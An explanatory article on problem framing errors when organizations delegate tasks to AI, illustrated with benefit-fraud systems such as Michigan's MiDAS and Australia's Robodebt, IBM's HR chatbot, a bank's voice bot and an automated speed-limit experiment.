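# Problem framing errors in decisions to delegate tasks to AI

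## What is a problem framing error?

Problem framing is deciding, before an organization trains, buys or prompts an AI system, what the problem is, which task would solve it, and what will count as success. A problem framing error, or framing error for short, is a mistake in those decisions that either defeats the goal even if the system does its task perfectly, or assigns the task to the wrong party. The wrong party may be a machine that cannot do the task well enough or should not make the decision, or people when a machine would do better. Most writing on AI failure concerns later stages, such as the data, the model or the way staff use it. Good work at those stages does not fix a framing error, and can hide one by making the system appear to be doing well.

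### One decision, from goal to system

A hypothetical benefits office pays some claimants too much and others too little, and its managers want fewer wrong payments. Engineers would call this goal a requirement, meaning a condition the organization wants to be true in the world. The requirement concerns claimants and their money, and does not yet involve software.

Someone in a meeting remarks that the losses are mostly fraud, and the office asks a supplier for "a model that detects fraud". This task replaces the goal of "fewer wrong payments" with "find dishonest claimants", although it sounds like a more technical wording of the same goal. The office has also decided, without much discussion, to use a model.

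The supplier needs something more exact, so it writes a specification, which describes what the system itself must do. For example, the system might have to score every claim overnight and put the 500 most suspicious in a queue for investigators. Whether this leads to fewer wrong payments depends on domain assumptions, which are beliefs about the world that must be true for the specification to satisfy the requirement. In this example, fraud must be the main cause of wrong payments, and investigators must work through the queue. If such an assumption is false, there may be a specification gap, where the system meets its specification but the requirement is still not satisfied.

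Then the supplier has to decide what the model will learn from. Fraud involves intent, so it is a construct, a quality the organization cares about but cannot observe directly. The model needs a target variable, the recorded quantity it learns to predict, and the obvious candidate is an investigator's past verdict of "fraud". The verdict is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct. If the supplier builds the system to optimize that proxy, the proxy becomes a proxy objective. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call this kind of translation from a goal to a prediction target "problem formulation". They spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated the problem as they worked, shaping it around the available data as much as the original goal.

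*Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the official statistics of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), shows how much a verdict can differ from the construct it is meant to measure. DWP classes an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand the effect, and reviewers have evidence or a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Because suspicion of intent is enough, a model trained on these labels would partly learn what makes reviewers suspicious. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, objected to the definition of fraud behind the previous year's figures for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. The department had classed £100 million of £160 million in overpayments as fraud, including cases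 in which nobody had established intent.

Last, the office chooses its measure of success, perhaps frauds caught or money recovered. Only then does anyone build the system.

### The flawless-system test

Suppose the supplier delivers a detector that flags every fraudulent claim and no honest one, and the office corrects each flagged payment at once. How many wrong payments remain?

According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department lost an estimated £6.8 billion to fraud in 2025–26. It overpaid another £2.0 billion because claimants made honest mistakes and £1.1 billion because officials did, and official mistakes also left claimants £1.2 billion short. The perfect detector therefore deals with £6.8 billion out of £11.1 billion and leaves about 39% of the wrong payments, by value, uncorrected, including all the underpayments. Recovering the £6.8 billion would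 be a major success by most standards, so the framing misses only part of the problem, and an office that knew these proportions might still choose to start with fraud. The error is to treat fraud as the whole problem. Payment errors in the United States are similarly mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) put federal payment errors for fiscal year 2025 at $186 billion, with fraud as one cause among several.

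A working test for most framing errors is to ask whether a flawless system, given the same assignment, would still miss the goal. If so, the framing is at fault; otherwise the fault is probably elsewhere, as it is in several well-known failures. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a formula that Idaho developed to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The state had to discard two-thirds of its historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical data. The problem there was bad data, and a sound formula might have served the purpose. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from the company Epic to predict sepsis, and outside researchers found it poorly calibrated for other hospital settings. The problem was a weak model, since a flawless sepsis predictor would be very useful. Las Vegas police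 ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable photographs, which is poor deployment.

The test does not depend on how bad the consequences were. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. A flawless fraud detector would have accused none of them, so the false accusations alone do not establish a framing error.

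From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which pupils would drop out of school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) records that the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did with them. Even perfect scores would not have helped pupils on their own because, as *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out, predicting a student's performance does not improve it unless someone then acts, for instance by providing a tutor. The schools could have acted on the scores, so whether this was a framing error or just poor deployment depends on what the state had planned. It was poor deployment if the state had planned for tutors who never arrived, but a framing error if nobody had worked out what the scores were for.

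Carer's Allowance is a real and harder case. A carer who earns even a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole week's payment, which is £83.30 at the 2025–26 rate. Since autumn 2018 the department has received automatic alerts, drawn from tax records, when a carer's pay appears to cross the limit. The software is a data feed with a simple ranking rule and doesn't use machine learning. Sayce found no evidence that the data were wrong. But staff processed only about half of the alerts from 2020–21 to 2023–24, and one alert stayed in the system for more than five years while carers' debts from overpayments kept growing. Between 2019 and 2024, one in five working carers on the benefit had an earnings-related overpayment.

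The understaffing was a result of the framing, not a separate deployment problem. The business case counted money saved, and processing half the alerts was enough to reach the savings target. Even if the alerts had been flawless, debts would still have built up under the same plan. Better detection would not have fixed the underlying cause either, which was that carers with fluctuating pay could not work out from the rules when they had gone over the limit. According to Sayce, processing every alert promptly would have helped by giving carers a chance to comply. The existing software could have supported this if it had been given a different task. The department has since raised the processing rate to 76% and has funding to process all incoming alerts.

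### Why capability needs a second test

Imagining a flawless system takes for granted that some system can do the job. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. A flawless version would easily pass the test, because the police would then know who the criminals are. But Raji and colleagues call such tasks conceptually impossible, since no plausible connection exists between the observable data and the thing to predict.

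They call other tasks practically impossible, and their main example is predictive policing. Crime is fairly well defined, but accurate data on when and where it occurs do not exist and, they argue, never will, because victims report unevenly and police find crime where they patrol. A task can also be practically impossible for some developers but feasible for others with better records. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, adopted the category as "Impossible AI", meaning systems that will never perform the task their makers claim they can. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "impossible tasks" more loosely, for goals beyond a given general-purpose system's capability.

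Under the looser usage, a task can stop being impossible as AI improves. AI has improved enormously since 2022, and tasks it lacked the skill to do then may be routine now. But however skilled AI becomes, it cannot recover crime records that nobody made or find evidence of guilt in a face that contains none. Anyone who calls a task impossible for AI should therefore say whether the obstacle is a lack of skill or missing information.

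So to find errors about capability, the office has to ask separately whether the task went to the right party. It has to compare the people and systems actually available, with the data each would have, and judge who would do the task better. It also has to ask who should have the authority to decide, because an office may have good reason to leave a task to an accountable official even if a system could do it. Asking whether the task went to the right party also reveals the opposite mistake, where an office keeps a task for its staff that AI would do better. The flawless-system test can't detect that mistake because there is no system to imagine as flawless.

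A model is weak if a competent team could fix it with data the team can get. If no such fix was available when the office made its decision, the error was delegating the task to the model. Many real projects will fall between these two cases, particularly where a vendor has promised a fix.

### The four errors

Framing errors fall into four kinds, and the benefits office could commit all of them in a single project.

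A benefits department that wants correct payments solves the wrong problem when it asks for fraud detection. British MPs made a related complaint about the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in February 2026. Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, reported that the Public Accounts Committee wanted the department to look beyond claimants' behaviour and do more to reduce its own staff's mistakes.

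Over-delegation means giving AI a task, or part of one, that it cannot do well enough or should not decide. The office would risk this if it stopped payments based on the fraud score alone. Someone has to judge what a particular claimant could reasonably be expected to understand, and an experienced caseworker may weigh factors that are not in the procedure. This is hidden judgment, the discretion that workers exercise in a task but that its official description leaves out.

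Under-delegation runs the other way. The office keeps for people a task that AI would do better, or as well at lower cost, with no good reason for a person to do it. The National Audit Office has complained since 2018–19 about something close to this. Some claimants misreport their income from other benefits, although the department's own records show what it pays them. The resulting overpayments came to an estimated £62 million in 2025–26, across the benefits it measured that year. An ordinary match between databases might catch most of them, with no AI at all, so the example is a near relative rather than a pure case. (The auditor also thinks the department should count these as its own errors; it counts them as the claimants'.)

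The office measures the wrong thing when its proxy for success doesn't match its goal. The real department aims to cut its overpayment rate to 2.8% by 2028–29, a target that doesn't count underpayments. In principle, it could reach the target while underpaying more people. There is no sign that this has happened, as the underpayment rate held steady at 0.4% in the latest statistics. But a system built to optimize the target alone would not take underpayments into account. Employers run the same risk when they want "good" sales staff and choose the applicants with the highest predicted sales, an example from Passi and Barocas.

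A problem framing error can occur without misalignment, which means a system pursuing something other than what the people it serves intend. For example, a fraud detector may do exactly what the managers intended and still be the wrong system to have ordered.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than machine learning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that social policy problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive description, and that talk of "optimal solutions" to them makes no sense without severe qualifications. They wrote that a plural society has no undisputed public good against which to check an answer.

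This is a problem for the flawless-system test, which needs a goal to check against. In the benefit figures, fraud is 69% of the problem for someone who cares only about overspending. The auditor asks whether payments match what Parliament laid down, so underpayments by officials count too, and fraud's share falls to 61%. A claimants' advocate might add the £3.7 billion that people missed because of their own mistakes, which the auditor reports but treats as regular spending, and fraud's share would then be 46%. The same perfect fraud detector therefore looks like a good answer or a rather poor one depending on who is asking. The test can't be used to decide between these goals, so somebody has to state the goal before running it, and it helps to write down whose goal it is.

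In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about machine learning, focusing on research into fair algorithms. They described five traps for people who abstract a system from its surroundings. Designers may model too little of the system (the framing trap, a narrower idea than a framing error), use a tool in a setting it does not suit (portability), or reduce a contested idea such as fairness to a formula (formalism). They may also overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it (the ripple effect), or fail to consider that the best solution may involve no technology (solutionism). Their example of the framing trap is a tool that scores defendants before trial. The designers can guarantee fair scores, but judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow the scores only some of the time. Solutionism bears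 most directly on delegation, because, as the paper points out, a team that starts from the technology and works outwards never asks whether to build it at all.

Raji and colleagues raised the opposite concern. They reviewed 283 cases of harm from AI and other data-driven systems and argued that scholars and policymakers too readily assume that the products work. In their view, worrying about badly chosen objectives presumes that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. That is a fair objection to using the flawless-system test alone, and a good reason to ask about the right party as well. They also list problem formulation among the choices that engineers make. It often is, but the manager who asked for "a model that detects fraud" may have formulated the problem without ever talking to an engineer.

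There is still little research on the moment when a problem is formulated. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. They note that most studies of abandonment look at systems already in use, and that later checks such as fairness evaluations may miss problems that began in the formulation. The reasons they list for giving up on a system include a target variable the team could not measure and undefined success criteria.

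## Which parts of a routine-looking task need judgment?

An office deciding whether to delegate a task usually works from a written description, such as a procedure manual or flow chart. A manager who relies on the description can miss judgment that it leaves out, and hand a decision to software without knowing that someone had been making it.

### What task descriptions leave out

Lucy Suchman, then an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied accounting staff for *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983). The official procedure for paying a bill was to match the invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, then send the money. In the case Suchman analysed, a bill was overdue and some paperwork was missing, so the staff had to piece together what the company had ordered, received and already paid for. When they finished, the file looked as though they had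 followed the steps. Suchman argued that clerks work to produce this orderly file, and that a designer who treats it as a record of how they worked will overlook much of what they did.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky traced discretion in public services to a different cause. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more cases than time, and their agencies' goals conflict, so they decide for themselves who gets attention and how strictly to apply a rule. Lipsky argued that these decisions together become the policy that the public actually gets. Agencies have little reason to put them in their manuals, because some are shortcuts and others break the rules. Some are also bad decisions. Lipsky described workers who favoured the clients most likely to succeed, which made the workers' own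 results look better. Finding hidden judgment in a task therefore doesn't prove that people should keep doing it.

Manuals omit some know-how because workers can't put it into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), arguing that programmers cannot write rules for a task that nobody can explain. He also discussed a way around this problem, letting a machine learn the task from examples. That approach has improved greatly since 2014, and current language models have learned much unwritten office know-how. A task can therefore be a good one to delegate even if nobody can write down how to do it.

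Suppose the manual at the hypothetical benefits office has one line about earnings: compare the pay a claimant declared with the pay the employer reported, and recover any overpayment. A caseworker first has to notice when a case is unusual, for instance when the employer's figure includes a redundancy payment. The caseworker may also have to correct a bad input by ringing an employer who entered the wrong month. If there was an overpayment, someone has to interpret intent, because a claimant who misread the form has not committed fraud. Someone may grant an exception to a claimant who missed the deadline while in hospital. Finally, a person is accountable for the result and must explain it to the claimant and defend it on appeal.

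Most mismatches need almost no judgment. The caseworker checks two numbers and sends a letter, and after a few hundred such cases the whole job looks routine.

### Ability and accountability

People do these hidden parts of the work for two reasons. Sometimes no available AI does the work well enough yet. In other cases, someone with authority has to make the decision and answer for it, however capable the AI is. To tell which reason applies, the office can ask which parts it would still give to a person if an AI matched its best caseworker at everything.

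Most of the work of noticing odd cases and repairing bad inputs would go to the system. These tasks depend on skill and access to information, so the share that needs a person shrinks as models improve. An office that last tested a model in 2024 should test again. The same is partly true of interpreting intent. A system might judge intent as well as a caseworker does if it can question the claimant and read the whole file, but not if it has only two payroll figures.

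Handling an exception takes skill to see that a rule will produce an absurd result in a particular case, and authority to waive the rule. Laws and employers give that authority to particular people, and a model does not gain it by becoming more accurate. Some decisions about exceptions also have no correct answer. Reasonable officials differ on how much hardship should excuse a missed deadline, and the public may want somebody it can question, overrule or dismiss to make the decision.

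An organization can answer for a decision that no person made. Banks do this for their cash machines, and nobody wants an official to approve each withdrawal. For small decisions that are easy to reverse, it is probably enough for someone to be responsible for the rule and deal with complaints. That is much harder to defend for a finding of fraud, which can cost a claimant thousands of dollars and damage their reputation.

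People can also use accountability as an excuse to delegate too little. If an official approves whatever the software recommends, the office is paying the official only to sign. The need for an accountable person won't necessarily shrink as AI improves, but a legislature can alter it by changing who may decide what.

### How MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud

Michigan handed over both kinds of judgment together when its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The aims were to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

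In a lawsuit brought by claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. The system searched claimants' records for discrepancies, flagged them, sent out questionnaires, ran the case through logic trees (fixed series of if-then rules) and decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. Collection was also automatic, and included intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages (taking money directly from someone's pay).

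Claimants had ten days to reply. The notice did not give the grounds for the suspicion, the U.S. District Court noted, and some people the agency accused never received a questionnaire. One yes-or-no question asked whether the claimant had "intentionally" given false information to get benefits. Failing to return the form also led to a fraud finding, according to a federal appeals court opinion.

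A mismatch between two records, followed by ten days of silence, could therefore lead MiDAS to find that someone had deliberately deceived the state. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had almost no evidence of it. A dishonest claimant would have answered "no" to the one direct question. State law set penalties of 400%. Wanda Stokes, who oversaw the agency, apologized in January 2017 but told the Associated Press (2017) that the agency could not lower those penalties on its own.

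Many of the mismatches were not real. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the whole period. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for every week, including the eight for which the claimant truthfully reported no pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Gilman (2026) discusses alongside MiDAS, also relied on averaging. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a fault in importing data. As a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

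That 93% comes from the state's first review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's director, Dale (2023), still used the figure in December 2023, although a much larger review had by then produced a somewhat lower one.

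The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published that larger review in August 2017 as *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It covered 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that software alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that MiDAS had referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

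The agency had alleged fraud against 49,910 people in all, some more than once. The Ford School says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The review counted reversed cases rather than people, so it can't confirm that number exactly, but its count is roughly consistent with it.

In most of the reversals, the agency concluded that residents had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS often identified improper payments correctly but wrongly attributed them to fraud.

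The cases that went to investigators came out better, though they may already have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a very poor result. An earlier update from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain that result. Of the 6,872 findings reversed by then in cases with some staff involvement, 72% had relied on averaged quarterly wages, which the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. The staff had started from the same bad figure as the software. In another 15%, the agency reversed its finding after it reached the claimant and learned something new. Staff involvement did little good when the staff neither questioned the input nor spoke to the claimant.

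MiDAS passes the flawless-system test, so the framing error was in the choice of who should do the task. Michigan asked software to judge intent from records that contained hardly any evidence of it, and more capable software would have had the same records. It also let the software penalize people before anyone had heard from them. Even in 2013, Michigan could reasonably have had software flag mismatches for a caseworker to investigate.

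The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015 and required trained staff to review them all. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes how the agency wrote its reforms into an agreement that ended a federal lawsuit in February 2017.

A separate case in the state courts took much longer. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, a former claimant, that he owed $19,910. Bauserman protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its finding void, and later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The ruling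 allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The parties agreed on a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only a fraction of the people MiDAS had accused, because an earlier ruling had limited the case to those who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reported that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them filed claims.

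Bauserman claimed that the state took property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The state could have faced the same claim with a far more accurate system if it had collected money in the same way. But the right to a hearing is not quite a right to a human decision-maker. Michigan's requirement for trained staff came from the agency's own reforms and the 2017 agreement.

### The requests IBM left to people

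IBM divided work between software and staff more deliberately, although it cut too much human support at first. In 2017 it launched AskHR, a chatbot for employees' questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. According to *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, by IBM's human resources chief Nickle LaMoreaux, employees ignored the chatbot while they could still phone or walk down the hall. In 2018 IBM shut the phone line and the email address and withdrew dedicated support from 21,000 first-line managers.

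Satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100, and has since risen to +74. IBM's *AskHR* attributes the recovery to automation and generative AI, but also to changes that let managers reach a live expert sooner.

AskHR handled more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024. LaMoreaux writes that the platform "contained" 94% of them and the other 6% went to a specialist. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* gives 94% as the containment rate for "common questions", which would be a less demanding measure. An employee who gives up without getting a correct answer may also be counted as contained.

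Fortune (2024) reported that people at IBM still handle cases such as low performance and misconduct. This is probably due in part to limits in AI ability that newer models have already reduced. A current model could gather the evidence in a misconduct case and compare it with company policy. But if the employee may lose their job, a person has to hear their side and be able to defend the decision, even with a better model.

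Quartz lists IBM among several firms that reversed AI-driven job cuts. It treats the 6% as proof that full automation has limits, and connects it with IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States. LaMoreaux gave a different reason for the hiring, saying that without new recruits the company would run out of experienced staff in a few years. IBM says the division of work is deliberate, with AI handling routine inquiries and people handling complex ones.

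IBM also reduced the need for judgment by simplifying its rules before automating them. It abolished a separate leave policy for employees competing in the Olympic Games and merged more than 25 types of leave into one. Simpler rules leave fewer exceptions for software to get wrong. They may also leave some decisions to people's discretion, since an employee competing in the Olympics presumably now has to ask someone for time off.

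### How much work remains

A figure such as 94% is a share of requests, and managers can easily mistake it for a share of the work. Suppose 1,000 requests take staff 10,000 minutes, and the 60 hardest take an hour each. Those 60 take 3,600 minutes in total, and the other 940 take 6,400. If AI handles all 940 without any help, it deals with 94% of the requests but saves only 64% of the staff's time.

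A manager who assumed that every request took the average ten minutes would expect 600 minutes of work to remain, but the real amount is 3,600. The share of time left equals the share of requests left multiplied by the ratio of their average length to the overall average. Here, that is 6% × 6 = 36%. The saving depends heavily on how long the hard requests take. With the total still at 10,000 minutes, it would be 82% if the hardest 60 took half an hour each and 28% if they took two hours.

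The saving is 64% only if nobody checks the AI's answers. Spending one minute checking each of the 940 would reduce it to about 55%. More requests would reduce it too. If the chatbot's convenience led employees to ask 20% more questions, with the same proportion of hard ones, the staff would have 4,320 minutes of difficult work instead of 3,600.

IBM reports a 40% cut in its human resources operating budget over four years, alongside a 94% containment rate. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the department does much more than answer questions. Still, a budget is unlikely to fall by the same percentage as the number of requests staff handle.

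The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many people it would still need. In June 2025 it put an AI voice bot on its inbound enquiries line to identify what callers wanted and pass them to the right specialist. It then placed 45 customer service roles under review. A spokesperson told iTnews that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones "that need empathy and experience" (*CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). The bank reversed the cuts on August 21, the Cootamundra Herald reported.

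According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and the roles were not redundant after all. It apologized and let the workers stay in their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

The Finance Sector Union gives a more specific account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. It says the bank had claimed that the bot reduced call volumes, when calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union also says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would continue for months.

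Neither the bank's statement nor the union's account supports Quartz's claim that the bot caused the surge in calls. The bot may have sorted calls well. The mistake they describe was to conclude from "the bot handles simple queries" that "we need 45 fewer people". That conclusion required the domain assumption that the number of calls needing a person would fall and stay down.

The bank has since automated much more. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, describes a platform that handles over two million conversations a month. Software identifies what a customer wants and routes the request. Simple questions go to a chatbot, while fraud disputes follow a fixed path. If a customer's language suggests vulnerability, a human specialist takes over, and an AI assistant supplies summaries and suggested replies. In May 2026, about 84.6% of self-service messaging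 interactions were resolved within the messaging channel.

Good phone workers used to notice when a customer was in trouble, even though nobody listed this as part of their job. The bank has now made it an explicit task and delegated it to software, while keeping the response for a person. That division seems sensible, but the specialist's work now depends on the software's first guess. A customer in serious difficulty who types a calm, ordinary question might never reach a specialist, and the conversation could still count towards the 84.6%.

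## Why does a clear written rule still leave gaps?

Software can follow a clear rule exactly while the organization misses its goal, so a task may need judgment even when a rule seems to cover it. This can happen even when the rule is as simple as a speed limit, which is a number, or a benefit rule, which may be a few lines of arithmetic. Software engineers explained why in the 1990s.

### What a specification depends on

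*Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gave the standard account of these gaps. Zave recalls that the work began because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these issues better.

They separate the machine, meaning the computer system that someone will build, from its environment, the part of the world that the project is about. Requirements concern the environment. A specification, as Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines it, gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain assumptions have to connect the two:

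W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S, so if the assumptions are true and the machine meets the specification, the organization gets what it wanted. Lecturers still teach this test to software students, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call it the Zave–Jackson validation formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

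Suppose the hypothetical benefits office wants anyone whose pay goes over the limit to receive a warning letter within 14 days of payday (R). The office assumes that employers report pay within 7 days and that the post takes at most 3 (W). The supplier promises that the software will post a letter within 5 days of receiving the employer's report (S). These delays can add up to 15 days, so R does not follow from W and S, even if the employers, the software and the postal service all perform as expected. S is too weak, and cutting the software's 5 days to 4 would fix it.

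If some employers take 10 days to report, the reasoning is still valid, because R would follow if W were true. But W is false, so some letters arrive on day 17. If the office corrects its assumption to 10 days, S becomes too weak again, because the software now has only one day to post each letter. An office can often repair a false assumption by demanding more of the software, provided it discovers the mistake in time.

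Testing the software against S would reveal neither problem. A tester feeds in an employer's report, checks that a letter goes out within the promised time, and records a pass. The test covers only the time between the report arriving and the letter leaving, so it can't show that employers report late or when the claimant gets the letter. Even a mathematical proof that the program satisfies S would leave both problems in place. To find them, someone has to add up the delays, compare the total with R, and check how long employers really take.

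Jackson's definition helps explain why the people building a system often miss such problems. A good specification lets programmers work without learning about employers or the post, so they have little reason to question what the office believes about either.

### Robodebt's false assumption

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used ordinary arithmetic rather than machine learning, is a costly example of a false W. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator.

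People's entitlements depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data gave totals for longer periods. The scheme therefore averaged each total across the fortnights, much as Michigan's MiDAS system did with quarterly wages. In the formula, R was to recover money from people who had received too much, and only from them. S was to calculate debts from averaged pay. S could satisfy R only if people earned about the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

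Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the next 13 on benefits with no pay. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, an invented rule that is simpler than the real one. Averaging would then produce an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, when the true debt is zero.

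A second person earns A$1,000 every fortnight all year, claims benefits for 13 of those fortnights and reports no pay. This person does owe A$5,200, but has the same yearly total as the first person, A$26,000. A program given only the total will produce the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it is written. Telling them apart requires other information, such as payslips.

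Robodebt also relied on the legal assumption that an averaged figure was enough to prove a debt. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes rejected this in its July 2023 report. According to a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, internal legal advice seems to have gone further, assuming that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, which would also justify a penalty. Holmes called this "an extraordinary assumption", since a penalty required compelling evidence that the person had broken the reporting rules. The assumption would have been wrong for the first claimant in the example, who had reported everything correctly.

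Officials had several chances to correct the mistake. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. SBS News reported that the Federal Court found averaging unlawful in 2019. That November, the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

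Holmes had expected to investigate how a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme. The preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. An anti-corruption watchdog later found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the watchdog did not refer its findings to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Writing down the assumptions behind a system won't help much if officials mislead the people who check them.

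The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. It recovered more than A$750 million, according to Canberra Daily. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, as the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records.

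The commission's evidence led to a further settlement, and in June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is over three times what the scheme recovered, although the total probably includes refunds and cancelled debts.

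Even the compensation for robodebt victims needed an exception to an income rule, because it could otherwise have counted as income and reduced the benefits that some of them now receive. Legislation to exempt the money from income testing and tax passed in September 2026, according to OPAX's bill-tracking page, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that victims should get their payments before the end of the year.

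### Automating a speed limit

Robodebt's formula was at least precise, but many rules that look precise leave programmers to supply part of the specification. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in an experiment with a speed limit. They presented it in 2013 in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper that later became a chapter of *Robot Law*.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue mock speeding tickets. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. All used the same driving data, from the onboard computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a detailed written specification that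 a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for a drive of 66 minutes, and the intent group issued one. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives these figures without saying whether they are group averages, and adds that the driver rarely broke the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. The larger figure works out at a ticket every eight seconds. Across the experiment, the count ran from zero to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*

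A speed limit leaves open when one offence ends and the next begins. An officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide this, because they take a reading, stop the car and write a ticket. A car's computer takes readings continuously, so a programmer has to decide whether a minute above the limit is one offence or dozens. The programmer also has to decide what to do about hills, which pushed the Prius over the limit even when its cruise control was set correctly.

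Speed limits worked tolerably well on the unwritten assumption that officers would check only occasionally and overlook small excesses. Constant monitoring makes that assumption false, even though the wording of the law stays the same. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that some of the inefficiency of human enforcement is valuable and that automated systems should preserve it. Their argument is easier to accept for speeding than for violent crime, where most people would want the police to catch every offender.

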